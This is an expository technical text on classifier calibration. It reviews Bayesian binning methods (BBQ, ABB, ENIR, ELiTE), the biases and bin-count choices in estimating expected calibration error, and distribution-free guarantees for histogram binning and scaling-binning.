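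This test strongly favours binning. Few people would calibrate a classifier with an AUC of 0.50, and plain histogram binning already achieves most of the improvement. In the January 2014 preprint that introduced ECE, Naeini and colleagues had tried kernel density estimation on what appear to be the same data and classifiers. This method calibrates each new score using calibration cases with nearby scores. For the linear classifier, kernel density estimation matches BBQ to two decimals on all five measures they reported. With the quadratic kernel, which suits the data, BBQ and isotonic regression perform equally well.

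The larger test used 30 real two-class datasets from public collections and three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes. On each dataset, Naeini and colleagues ranked the classifier's own probabilities and those from the four recalibration methods from best to worst, then averaged the ranks over the datasets. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. Where they did, they compared BBQ with each of the other methods using Holm's procedure, which sets stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons. With five methods and 30 datasets, the difference between two average ranks has a standard error of about 0.41, so a difference has to be nearly a full rank or more to count as significant.

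BBQ had significantly lower ECE and MCE than every other method for all three classifiers. On RMSE, it beat the uncalibrated classifier, histogram binning and Platt scaling, but tied with isotonic regression. Its AUC was significantly higher than histogram binning's and did not differ significantly from that of isotonic regression or the uncalibrated classifier. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the methods.

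The tie on RMSE makes the wins on ECE and MCE less important. RMSE also reflects refinement error, so a method can improve calibration but lose some of the resulting gain in RMSE by merging scores. Small calibration gaps also have little effect on a squared measure, since a gap of 0.03 in every bin adds only 0.0009 to the Brier score. The tests compare ranks, so they show that BBQ usually had the lower ECE, but not by how much. These results mildly favor BBQ over isotonic regression.

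The 2015 paper's tests included no neural networks, but Guo and colleagues applied BBQ to them two years later. Naeini and colleagues also left problems with more than two classes to future work. Naeini's dissertation, *Obtaining Accurate Probabilities Using Classifier Calibration* (Pakdaman Naeini, 2016), addressed these problems by extending Platt scaling rather than BBQ.

### The charity mailing again

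In the 2014 preprint, Naeini and colleagues proved error bounds for histogram binning and reused Zadrozny and Elkan's charity data. They trained three classifiers to predict who would donate and a separate model to predict how much, then compared the profit from each set of probabilities. The comparison did not include BBQ. The two methods they proposed in the preprint were kernel density estimation and a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian model of how the scores are distributed in each class.

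| Profit in dollars | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 10,560 | 7,885 | 10,560 |
| Histogram binning | 13,183 | 11,631 | 13,480 |
| Platt scaling | 13,444 | 10,259 | 13,080 |
| Isotonic regression | 13,690 | 10,816 | 11,771 |
| Kernel density estimation | 12,998 | 12,037 | 13,118 |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 13,696 | 12,631 | 13,544 |

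Every method raised the profit with every classifier. The preprint's text gives the gain as "at least $3000", but only five of the fifteen gains in its table are that large. All fifteen range from $1,211 (isotonic regression with the support vector machine) to $4,746 (the Dirichlet process mixture with naive Bayes).

Two of the uncalibrated classifiers earned $10,560, exactly what Zadrozny and Elkan had reported for writing to everyone. Their probabilities were probably so inflated that nobody fell below the threshold. This also explains why any reasonable recalibration helped so much, since it only had to lower the probabilities enough to exclude the least promising people.

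Once the probabilities were roughly right, a lower ECE did not reliably mean more profit. With logistic regression, kernel density estimation had the lowest ECE of the five methods, 0.002, and the lowest profit. Isotonic regression had the highest ECE, 0.013, and almost the highest profit. The profits come from a single test set, so differences of a few hundred dollars may be chance. (Naeini and colleagues also calibrated on the same cases they had trained on. They report no overfitting, but these were simple classifiers with over 95,000 training cases.)

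### ABB, ENIR and ELiTE

Before BBQ, Naeini and colleagues had proposed a method that averages over all possible binnings, Averaging over Bayesian Binnings (ABB), in their other preprint of January 2014. A variant, SBB, selects the single binning with the highest score. Both use a uniform prior in each bin, equivalent to two imaginary cases per bin, whereas BBQ's prior divides two imaginary cases among all the bins. After one positive case in a bin, ABB and SBB therefore predict 2/3 for the next case in that bin, which is far less extreme than the prediction under BBQ's prior when there are many bins.

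There are 2^(N−1) possible binnings, too many to score one by one. Because a binning's score is a product over its bins, dynamic programming can build the best binning of the first 100 cases from the best binnings of shorter lists. This reduces the work to the order of N² steps. For each possible bin containing the new score, the preprint's formula for ABB multiplies the bin's score by the scores of the best binnings to its left and right. An exact average would use the sum of the scores of all binnings on each side, so the formula as written is an approximation.

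The preprint's results support averaging binnings (ABB) rather than selecting one (SBB). In 11 tests, two on simulated data and nine on real data, SBB had a higher ECE than histogram binning nine times, and ABB had a lower ECE than histogram binning eight times. On a census dataset with naive Bayes, for example, the ECE was 0.078 for histogram binning, 0.114 for SBB and 0.062 for ABB. The test sets had 600 cases or fewer and the preprint gives no significance tests, so any single comparison is weak evidence, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent.

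ABB's weakness is its running time. It needs on the order of N² steps to fit and, without caching, another N² for every prediction. Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper (2016) say in *Binary Classifier Calibration Using an Ensemble of Linear Trend Estimation* that they developed BBQ to address this problem. BBQ needs about N log N steps to fit and log N per prediction. They also found that ABB and BBQ performed similarly on small datasets, where both could run, which suggests that BBQ loses little by considering only equal-mass bins.

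The next method addressed a different weakness. *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) objects that BBQ ignores the classifier's ranking, although people rarely calibrate a classifier that ranks badly. Isotonic regression goes to the other extreme and treats the ranking as if it were always right. The proposed method, ENIR, allows violations of the ranking but penalises them. For calibration cases sorted by score, with labels y_i, it looks for probabilities p_i that minimise

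½ Σ (p_i − y_i)² + λ Σ max(0, p_i − p_(i+1))

The second sum adds up all the drops from one case to the next, and λ sets how heavily they are penalised. For the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 from the earlier example of isotonic regression, the solution with λ = 0 equals the labels. With λ = 0.2, it is 0, 0.8, 0.2, 1, and from λ = 0.5 upwards it is 0, ½, ½, 1, the isotonic solution. As λ rises, neighbouring groups merge and never split, so an algorithm can find all the solutions in about N log N steps. ENIR then averages them, with weights from the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises the number of groups.

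The dissertation gives a real example of the problem ENIR addresses. With logistic regression on a dataset of liver disorders and five equal-mass bins, the event was more frequent in the lowest bin than in the second. Isotonic regression would merge the two bins, which is right only if the difference is noise. ENIR's weighted average is a compromise between merging the bins and keeping them separate. A later journal article, *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (Pakdaman Naeini, 2017), reports that on real data ENIR was often significantly better than the methods compared with it and never significantly worse.

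Histogram binning, isotonic regression, ABB and BBQ all produce maps made of flat pieces, with a jump at each edge. ELiTE, the method in Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper's 2016 paper, instead fits a continuous line made of straight segments. It penalises changes in slope, so the line bends only where the better fit outweighs the penalty. It fits 50 such lines with different penalties and averages them, again with weights that balance fit against complexity.

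Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper compared ELiTE with BBQ and the older methods on 35 two-class datasets, again calibrating on the training data. ELiTE lowered the ECE by an average of 56 to 76 percent compared with uncalibrated support vector machines, and 18 to 40 percent compared with uncalibrated logistic regression (95 percent confidence intervals). ELiTE was significantly better than BBQ on AUC and RMSE with all three classifiers, but on ECE only with logistic regression. One would expect this if flat steps mainly reduce refinement, since a sloping line can give different probabilities to cases that would get the same probability in a bin.

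## How far can a binned calibration error be trusted?

Within a bin, scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low, which makes the ECE too small, while random variation in the bin frequencies makes it too large. Using more bins reduces the first error and increases the second. Papers often discuss only one of these errors. As a rough guide, an ECE of 0.10 on several thousand test cases is good evidence of miscalibration, but a perfectly calibrated classifier can easily have an ECE of 0.01.

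### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a bin runs from 0.6 to 0.7. Half of its cases have a score of 0.62, and the event happens in 72 percent of them. The other half have a score of 0.68, and the event happens in 58 percent. The mean score and the overall frequency are both 0.65, so the measured gap is zero, although every score is off by 0.10. Collecting more test cases would not reveal these errors, because the gap is also zero in the whole population.

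Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that this effect only ever lowers the estimate. Let the binned error be the ECE that a given set of bins would show with unlimited test data. For any classifier and any bins, the binned error is at most the true calibration error. With absolute gaps, this follows from the triangle inequality. If r is the true frequency at a score minus the score itself, then in each bin

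|average of r| ≤ average of |r|

and adding up the bins, weighted by their size, gives the result. The two sides are equal when r has the same sign throughout the bin. An ECE with absolute gaps therefore loses nothing in a bin where all the scores are too high. It loses something only where the classifier switches between too high and too low.

In principle, binning can hide a large calibration error. With 15 equal-width bins, the middle bin runs from about 0.467 to 0.533. If half of its cases have a score of 0.495 and are always positive, and the other half have a score of 0.505 and are never positive, the measured gap is zero and the true error is 0.505. Kumar and colleagues show that for any set of bins there is a population with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. Real classifiers are very unlikely to behave like this, since the frequency of positives would have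 to drop from 1 to 0 over a hundredth of the score range. But ruling it out requires assuming that the frequency changes smoothly with the score, which test data can't confirm.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much error binning hides in practice using VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 images to recalibrate its confidence with Platt scaling, 5,000 to place equal-mass bins, and 25,000 to measure the error, as the square root of the average squared gap. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and when they averaged absolute gaps instead.

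This matters for comparisons between recalibration methods. Platt and temperature scaling return a continuous range of probabilities, so different values share a bin and their errors can cancel. Histogram binning returns only a few distinct values, and an analyst who gives each value its own bin hides nothing. A comparison by ECE can therefore flatter scaling methods. (Kumar and colleagues' own method, the scaling-binning calibrator, fits a scaling function and then bins its output, partly to make the error measurable.)

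### Noise in the bin frequencies

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated and a bin has k test cases, all with score p, the observed frequency o has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k. It will almost never equal p exactly, and the absolute value turns every deviation into a positive gap.

For moderately large k, the deviation o − p is roughly normal with standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)/k). The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is σ·√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The expected gap is therefore

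√(2p(1 − p) / (πk))

In a perfectly calibrated bin with confidence p = 0.5 and k = 100 test cases, sampling noise produces an average gap of about 0.04 between accuracy and confidence. If all the bins are like this, the ECE is also about 0.04 on average, although the true calibration error is zero. With n test cases in B equal-mass bins, k is n/B, so the noise is proportional to √(B/n). Halving it takes four times as many test cases or a quarter as many bins.

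The noise is smaller when scores are near 0 or 1, but so are the ECEs reported there. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores around 0.95 and 10,000 test cases sorted into 15 equal-mass bins, the formula gives an expected ECE of about 0.007. The recalibrated CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier had an ECE of 0.0054 on 10,000 images. Its bins were equal-width, so the comparison is only approximate, but an ECE of that size is weak evidence about whether any miscalibration is left.

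Noise adds much less when the true gap is large, because positive and negative deviations then cancel instead of both counting as error. With 100 cases per bin and frequencies near one half, a normal approximation gives these averages:

| True gap in every bin | Average ECE | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.001 |

An ECE can therefore show that a classifier is badly calibrated, but it can't distinguish good calibration from perfect calibration. The true calibration errors in the first two rows differ by 0.02, while the average ECEs differ by only 0.003. This is a problem for research on recalibration, because the methods being compared have usually removed most of the error already.

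Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations. They drew scores distributed like those of a real CIFAR-10 network, then drew labels so that the simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated. Across a million simulated test sets of 200 cases each, the ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large, even though the true error was zero. In further simulations, the upward bias grew as the true error shrank.

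Noise also complicates the ImageNet result. If 25,000 images go into 100 bins, noise alone can give a perfectly calibrated classifier a root-mean-square gap of up to 0.03. Some of the rise from 0.02 to 0.04 may therefore be noise rather than error that the coarser bins had hidden. This makes the factor of two less certain than the proposition that binning can only hide error.

### The number of bins

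Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, analysed both errors together. They proved that the average ECE is at least as large as the binned error. Since the binned error is at most the true error, the average ECE can be above or below the true error.

To limit the hidden error, they assume that the true frequency changes at most L times as fast as the score. For B equal-width bins and n test cases, the average distance between the ECE and the true calibration error is then at most

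(1 + L)/B + √(2B · ln 2 / n)

The first term limits the hidden error and the second limits the noise. With L = 1 and 10,000 test cases, the terms are:

| Bins | Limit on hidden error | Limit on noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.026 | 0.426 |
| 15 | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.179 |
| 49 | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.123 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.177 |

The total is lowest at about 49 bins. In general, the best number of bins grows in proportion to n^(1/3), and the total shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). With eight times as many test cases, the best number of bins doubles and the total halves. This rate is slow, and Futami and Fujisawa show that their bound for binning does not improve even if the frequency curve is smoother than they assumed.

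These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually far smaller. With 49 bins and scores near one half, for example, the noise formula gives 0.028, a third of the limit in the table. A guarantee of 0.12 is useless for a classifier with an ECE of 0.02. The result does show that the number of bins should grow with the test set, in proportion to n^(1/3), but the constant of proportionality depends on L, which is unknown. Roelofs and colleagues also found in their simulations that the best number of bins grows with the sample and depends on the distribution of the scores and the shape of the calibration curve. The customary 10 or 15 bins therefore can't be right for every test set.

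More recent work has mostly confirmed these results. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the squared version of the error has a bias that disappears with more data only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test cases. Otherwise each bin still holds only a few cases, however large the test set becomes. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, also obtain the n^(1/3) rule and add a third source of error, wrong labels. Suppose an annotator mislabels 10 percent of the positives and 10 percent of the negatives. A group with a true frequency of 0.90 then appears to have a frequency of 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, so a perfectly calibrated classifier shows a gap of 0.08 for that group. Adding test cases or changing the number of bins does not remove this gap. Hanada and Futami correct for it with estimates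 of each annotator's error rates.

The choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins also matters. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* points out that neural networks tend to be very confident, so most of their predictions fall into one or two equal-width bins. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins consistently had the smaller bias. These simulations are a better guide here than Futami and Fujisawa's worst-case limit, which is looser for equal-mass bins, because a looser limit does not mean a larger error in practice.

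### Subtracting the noise

Squared gaps are easier to correct than absolute ones. In a bin where the true gap is g, the average squared gap is g² plus the variance of the observed frequency, and the data provide an estimate of that variance. Two papers in meteorology, by Bröcker and by Ferro and Fricker, proposed subtracting it in 2012. With n_i cases in bin i, the debiased estimate of the squared error is

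Σ P(i) · [(o_i − e_i)² − o_i(1 − o_i)/(n_i − 1)]

In a bin of 100 cases with a mean score of 0.50 and an observed frequency of 0.56, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.56 · 0.44 / 99, or about 0.0025. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.0011, equivalent to a gap of 0.033 instead of 0.06. With an observed frequency of 0.53, the result would be −0.0016. A negative total means that the gaps are no larger than noise would explain, and analysts usually report it as zero.

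Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction also reduces the amount of test data needed. They considered a classifier that returns B different probabilities, none of them too rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, estimating its squared error to within half of the error's value takes a number of test cases proportional to B without the correction and to √B with it. Going from 25 to 100 bins therefore takes four times as much data without the correction and twice as much with it. The correction helps because the bias is upward in every bin and adds up, whereas the random errors that remain after the correction partly cancel across bins. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 10 or 100 bins per class, the debiased estimates were closer than the uncorrected ones to the error on the full evaluation set, especially with many bins or few cases.

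The correction does not remove the hidden error, so the debiased estimate is, on average, either correct or too low. Using more bins reduces the hidden error without bringing back the upward bias, but it makes the estimate more variable. The debiased version therefore seems the best default for anyone who can work with squared gaps. No equally exact correction exists for the absolute gaps in the ordinary ECE. Kumar and colleagues propose an approximate one that worked well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but has no guarantee.

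### Stopping when the frequencies fall out of order

Roelofs and colleagues propose to choose the number of bins from the data. Their monotone sweep starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time for as long as the observed frequencies never fall from one bin to the next. It then computes the ECE with the last number of bins that passed. Suppose twelve cases, sorted by score, have these labels:

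0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1

With two bins, the frequencies are 0.17 and 0.83, and with three they are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. With four bins, the frequency falls from 0.33 in the first bin to 0 in the second, so the sweep stops at three. A higher score should mean a higher frequency, so a fall suggests that the bins have become too small to average out the noise.

Roelofs and colleagues tested the sweep on simulated data, for which they knew the true calibration error. They generated the data from smooth curves fitted to the scores and calibration of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On average, the sweep's absolute bias was about a third smaller than that of the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins, but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated classifiers.

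They also checked how often each measure identified the best recalibration method among histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. The standard ECE identified it for three of the ten networks, about what random choice would achieve, and the sweep identified it for seven.

These tests favour the sweep because the curves that Roelofs and colleagues fitted were all monotone, as the sweep assumes. Some classifiers violate this assumption, such as the linear support vector machine that Naeini and colleagues tried on data with an oval class boundary. For such a classifier, the sweep can stop after one or two bins and miss nearly all of the miscalibration. The sweep is a reasonable choice for neural networks that rank cases well, but a reliability diagram with more bins is a useful check.

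### Intervals and tests

Many papers put a bootstrap interval around an ECE. The analyst draws new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and recomputes the ECE on each. This shows how much the estimate varies, but it also increases the bias, because resampling adds noise about as large as the noise already in the data. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of 0.04 on average, the resampled values average about 0.04 · √2, or 0.056. An interval made from the middle 90 percent of those values will be too high, and it can't include zero unless some resample has no gap in any bin.

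*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) starts from a debiased estimate of the squared error. With suitable scaling, this estimate follows a normal distribution in large samples, which gives a confidence interval without resampling. Binning still hides some error, but the hidden error shrinks with the square of the bin width if the true frequency changes at a limited rate.

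A test can check only whether the observed ECE is larger than a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce. The analyst keeps the scores, then repeatedly draws artificial labels with those probabilities and computes the ECE. If the real ECE is higher than 95 percent of the artificial ones, the classifier is probably miscalibrated. This comparison accounts for the upward bias because the artificial values contain the same noise.

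Even so, small errors are hard to detect. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, detecting a true calibration error of 2 percent took more than 10,000 test cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10 percent could be detected reliably. These limits applied to both the sweep and the standard ECE, although the sweep missed fewer miscalibrated classifiers.

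The best number of bins for testing whether forecasts are miscalibrated differs from the best number for estimating by how much. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, studies forecasts of a continuous quantity, where calibration means that the outcomes are spread evenly over the percentiles of the forecasts. He recommends using as many bins as possible while leaving the test enough power, and derives that limit. With 5,000 cases, a miscalibration of 0.127 on his scale and a combined error rate of 10 percent, the limit is 303 bins. In his example, the miscalibration oscillates 50 times across the range, so 15 bins would average nearly all of it away. The limit grows with the square of the sample size, far faster than the n^(1/3) rule, because detecting miscalibration is easier than measuring it. The limit of 303 does not apply to classifiers, whose calibration error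 is a different quantity.

### ECE as recalibration fitted to the test set

Computing an ECE amounts to fitting histogram binning to the test data, which helps explain both errors. As Ferrer and Ramos point out, the ECE is too high if the fitted map overfits, and too low if the map is too crude to follow the true frequencies. The first is the error from noise, and the second is the error from cancellation.

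The description needs one correction. In the bin with scores of 0.62 and 0.68, histogram binning would replace both with 0.65, an average change of 0.03, yet the ECE is zero. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) prove in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* that the ECE corresponds to a map that moves all the scores in a bin by the same amount, o − e. Here o − e is zero, so the map leaves both scores unchanged. On a graph, the map is a row of separate line segments, each rising at 45 degrees, rather than the flat steps of histogram binning.

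On this view, an analyst can tune the number of bins by cross-validation. The analyst divides the test set into, say, ten parts, fits the shifts on nine, measures the squared error on the tenth, and repeats this for each part and each number of bins. The true frequencies are unknown, but by the same algebra as for the Brier score, a map with a lower expected squared error on new labels is also closer to the true frequencies.

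Kängsepp and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-5m, a collection of about five million artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10, which let them estimate the true calibration map from a million extra images. They evaluated six recalibration methods with test sets of 1,000 to 10,000 cases. With 15 equal-mass bins, the fitted map was off by 0.0095 on average, compared with 0.0086 for the sweep and 0.0085 for cross-validation. For the total calibration error, however, 15 bins with the noise correction were among the best of ten methods, while cross-validation came seventh and eighth in the two kinds of task. A map can be wrong in many places and still have about the right average distance from the diagonal, so the best reliability diagram and the best ECE may need different bins.

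Ferrer and Ramos measure calibration error as the improvement in a proper score after recalibration, and they propose fitting the recalibration map on data that the evaluation doesn't use. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 100 cases per bin and scores near one half, recalibration appears to lower the Brier score by 0.0025 on the cases used to fit the map. On new cases it raises the score by 0.0025, because the map fits only noise. A held-out estimate is therefore too low on average. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested estimators in *V-ECE* on a benchmark with known true errors. Most estimators fitted on the test cases themselves were too high in 69 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for cross-validated ones.

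Small differences between methods are hard to measure with either approach. Kängsepp and colleagues also compared each estimator's ranking of the six recalibration methods with the true ranking, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. The best estimator, isotonic regression fitted to the test set, reached 0.55 for separating one class from the rest and 0.66 for confidence. Equal-mass bins with a cross-validated number of bins reached 0.44 and 0.56.

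## What does histogram binning guarantee, and how much data does it need?

Histogram binning returns one value per bin, so its calibration error comes only from the difference between a bin's observed frequency and its true frequency. Standard statistical results bound that difference for any classifier and any population, which is not possible for Platt scaling or temperature scaling. These guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the calibration set, and they need thousands of calibration cases to be useful.

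### The three theorems of 2014

In the preprint that introduced ECE, Naeini and colleagues proved three theorems about histogram binning with B equal-mass bins and N calibration cases. The first limits the MCE. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

MCE ≤ √(2B · ln(2B/δ) / N)

The MCE here is the largest gap in unlimited test data. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of independent 0-or-1 labels differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. In a bin with N/B cases, the observed frequency is off by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²/B). Adding this up over the B bins bounds the probability that any of them is off by more than ε. Each bin used to measure the MCE may combine several fitted bins, but its gap can't exceed the largest of theirs.

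With ten bins and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.35 for 1,000 cases and 0.11 for 10,000. These limits are twice as large as necessary, because partway through the proof the exponent shrinks to a quarter of what Hoeffding's inequality allows. With the full exponent, the limits are 0.17 and 0.055, respectively.

The second theorem states that the ECE shrinks in proportion to √(B/N). A bin's observed frequency has a standard error of at most ½·√(B/N), so the average gap is at most 0.05 for ten bins and 1,000 cases. Because the ECE averages over bins, the bound needs no logarithm to cover the worst one. The preprint's proof treats the number of fitted bins that share an evaluation bin as constant, although it can grow with B. The rate is still correct, because averaging the errors of those bins, instead of bounding the largest, removes that factor.

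The third theorem limits the loss of AUC to the order of 1/B. If a positive and a negative case are in different bins, binning reverses their order only when the higher bin has the lower observed frequency. With enough data, this happens only when events are truly less frequent in the higher bin, so the reversal improves the ranking. If both cases are in the same bin, binning ties them, and AUC counts a tie as half a correctly ordered pair, so the loss is at most half a pair. A random positive and a random negative case share a bin with probability at most 1/B, because bins with many positives have few negatives. The AUC therefore falls by at most 1/(2B), or 0.05 with ten bins. In the earlier eight-case example with two bins, the limit is 0.25 and the loss was 0.19.

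This limit doesn't shrink with more data unless B grows too. For both the calibration error and the ranking loss to approach zero, B has to grow with N, but slowly enough that N/(B·log B) also grows without bound.

Naeini and colleagues also measured how the size of the calibration set affected the results, using their simulated data with the oval class boundary. They trained each support vector machine on 1,000 cases, tested it on 10,000, and averaged ten runs for each size. The table gives the ECE.

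| Calibration cases | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Quadratic kernel | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

With a fixed number of bins, ten times as many cases should cut the error to about a third. The linear classifier's ECE falls at that rate at first and then more slowly. Noise in the test set explains at least some of the slowdown. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.013 on ten bins of 1,000 test cases each, with frequencies near one half.

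Naeini and colleagues concluded from this experiment that about 1,000 cases are enough for good calibration. With that many cases, the theorems still allow a gap of up to 0.35 in the worst bin.

### Edges that come from the same data

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a bin whose edges are fixed in advance. Equal-mass edges depend on the calibration scores, but the 2014 proofs apply the inequality as if the edges were fixed. This matters because a case whose score falls exactly on an edge is not a random draw from its bin.

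Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, avoided the problem by splitting the calibration set, using one part to place the edges and the other to estimate the frequencies. This takes a lot of data. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, calculated that with ten bins, the splitting method needs about 17,500 cases to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 90 percent probability, and 8,000 of those cases are used only to place the edges.

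Gupta and Ramdas then proved that splitting the data is unnecessary. Suppose 2m + 1 calibration cases are divided into two bins at the median score. Given the median, the m cases below it behave exactly like m independent draws from the part of the population with scores below it, and the same holds for the m cases above. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each bin, provided the analyst leaves out the median case. The same reasoning works for any number of bins, because once the edges are known, the scores between two edges don't depend on the scores outside them.

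With probability at least 1 − α, the gap in every bin is then at most

√(ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊N/B⌋ − 1)))

where ⌊N/B⌋ is N/B rounded down. Zadrozny and Elkan's original algorithm keeps the cases on the edges, which adds at most 1/⌊N/B⌋. The result is close to half the 2014 limit on the MCE, so that limit holds after all. (Tied scores break the argument, but adding a tiny random number to each score restores it.)

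The proof requires bin edges that depend only on the scores. Isotonic regression and BBQ also use the labels to choose or weight their bins, and Gupta and Ramdas leave guarantees for them as an open problem. More complicated settings may still require separate data for choosing the bins. For example, Hanada and Futami prove a guarantee for histogram binning with unreliable labels, but only for bins chosen independently of the recalibration data.

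### Marginal and conditional guarantees

The guarantee above is conditional, meaning it covers every predicted value at once. A marginal guarantee is weaker because it requires only that, for a random calibration set and a random new case, the gap at that case's prediction is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose a recalibrated classifier returns 0.2 for 90 percent of cases and 0.8 for the rest, and the true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.6. The gap is 0.1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The classifier therefore meets a marginal requirement with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, but it fails the conditional requirement for any ε below 0.2. If 0.8 means a high risk of disease, the marginal guarantee could leave out the high-risk patients, who matter most.

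For ten bins, a gap of at most 0.1 and a failure probability of 10 percent, the proofs require about this many calibration cases:

| Guarantee | Cases |
|---|---|
| Marginal, with splitting | 17,500 |
| Conditional, without splitting | 2,900 |
| Marginal, without splitting | 1,500 |

Gupta and Ramdas compared these numbers with results on a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, where the predicted event is a default. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 customers, applied Platt scaling with another 5,000, and then drew 100 different calibration and test sets from the rest. Histogram binning reached the marginal target with 1,000 cases when they split the data and with 500 when they did not. With 3,000 or more cases, the guarantee for the method without splitting was close to its measured performance. Isotonic regression and equal-width binning did well on the marginal criterion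 but failed the conditional one, because some of their bins held few cases and had large errors.

A gap of 0.1 is still large. The required number of cases grows with 1/ε², so a conditional guarantee of ε = 0.02 with ten bins requires about 66,000 cases. Few calibration sets are that large, and differences between recalibration methods are often no larger than 0.02.

### Why scaling methods can't have such a guarantee

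Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas also proved that a method that always maps different scores to different outputs cannot have a guarantee that holds for every classifier and every population and becomes exact as the calibration set grows. Platt scaling and temperature scaling therefore cannot have such a guarantee. The theorem applies when a classifier's scores can take any value in an interval, which is true of nearly all standard models, and when the failure probability α is a constant below one half.

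Continuous scores almost never repeat, which limits how accurately any method can guarantee to estimate the true frequency at each score. Suppose the event has probability 0.5 at every score in one population, while in another a coin flip has permanently fixed the label at each score to 0 or 1. A calibration set that contains each score at most once has the same distribution in both. If a method outputs q and guarantees that q is within ε of the true frequency, the range from q − ε to q + ε must therefore usually contain 0.5 and also usually contain the right label, so it cannot be narrow. Gupta and colleagues show that 2ε must be at least 0.5 − α, where α is the allowed probability of failure. With α = 0.1, the guaranteed gap cannot fall below 0.2, however large the calibration set.

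The theorem shows that any guarantee about a scaling method has to assume something about how the frequency varies with the score, such as that it changes smoothly, and test data can't confirm that assumption. It does not show that Platt scaling works badly on real data. The second population is very unusual, since its frequencies jump between 0 and 1 from one score to the next. When the frequency changes smoothly, its value at one score is informative about its value at nearby scores, and a sigmoid that fits the true curve is well calibrated.

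Histogram binning estimates one frequency per bin from many cases, instead of one per score. Its guarantee applies to the bin as a whole, not to each score inside it, so it can hold even when it is nearly useless. For example, with a single bin, 150 cases guarantee with 90 percent probability that the estimated frequency is within 0.1 of the true one, but every case then gets the same prediction, the estimated base rate.

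### Fitting a curve before binning

The scaling-binning calibrator of Kumar and colleagues combines the two approaches. It divides the calibration set into three parts and uses one for each step:

1. Fit a scaling function, such as a sigmoid, to the labels.
2. Place the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of fitted values.
3. Average the fitted values in each bin, and return that average for every new case in the bin.

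Histogram binning would average the labels in the last step, and labels are much noisier than fitted values. Suppose a bin covers fitted values from 0.6 to 0.7 and holds 100 cases. If about 65 percent of the labels are 1, their average has a standard error of 0.048. If the fitted values are spread evenly over the bin, their average has a standard error of only 0.003.

Averaging fitted values instead of labels also changes how the error depends on the number of bins. If n cases are used for averaging, a bin with a share p of them holds about np cases. A label has a variance of at most 1/4, so averaging labels adds at most p · 1/(4np) = 1/(4n) per bin to the expected squared error, or at most B/(4n) over B bins. In a bin of width w, a fitted value has a variance of at most w²/4, so the bin adds at most w²/(4n). The widths sum to 1, so the total is at most 1/(4n) for any number of bins.

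To reach a calibration error of ε, histogram binning therefore needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε², while scaling-binning needs one proportional to 1/ε² + B, ignoring logarithms. The 1/ε² covers the fitting of the curve, and the B is there because every bin still needs some cases. With 100 bins and ε = 0.02, the two expressions are 250,000 and 2,600. (These show how the requirements grow and are not actual case counts, since each has an unknown constant in front.)

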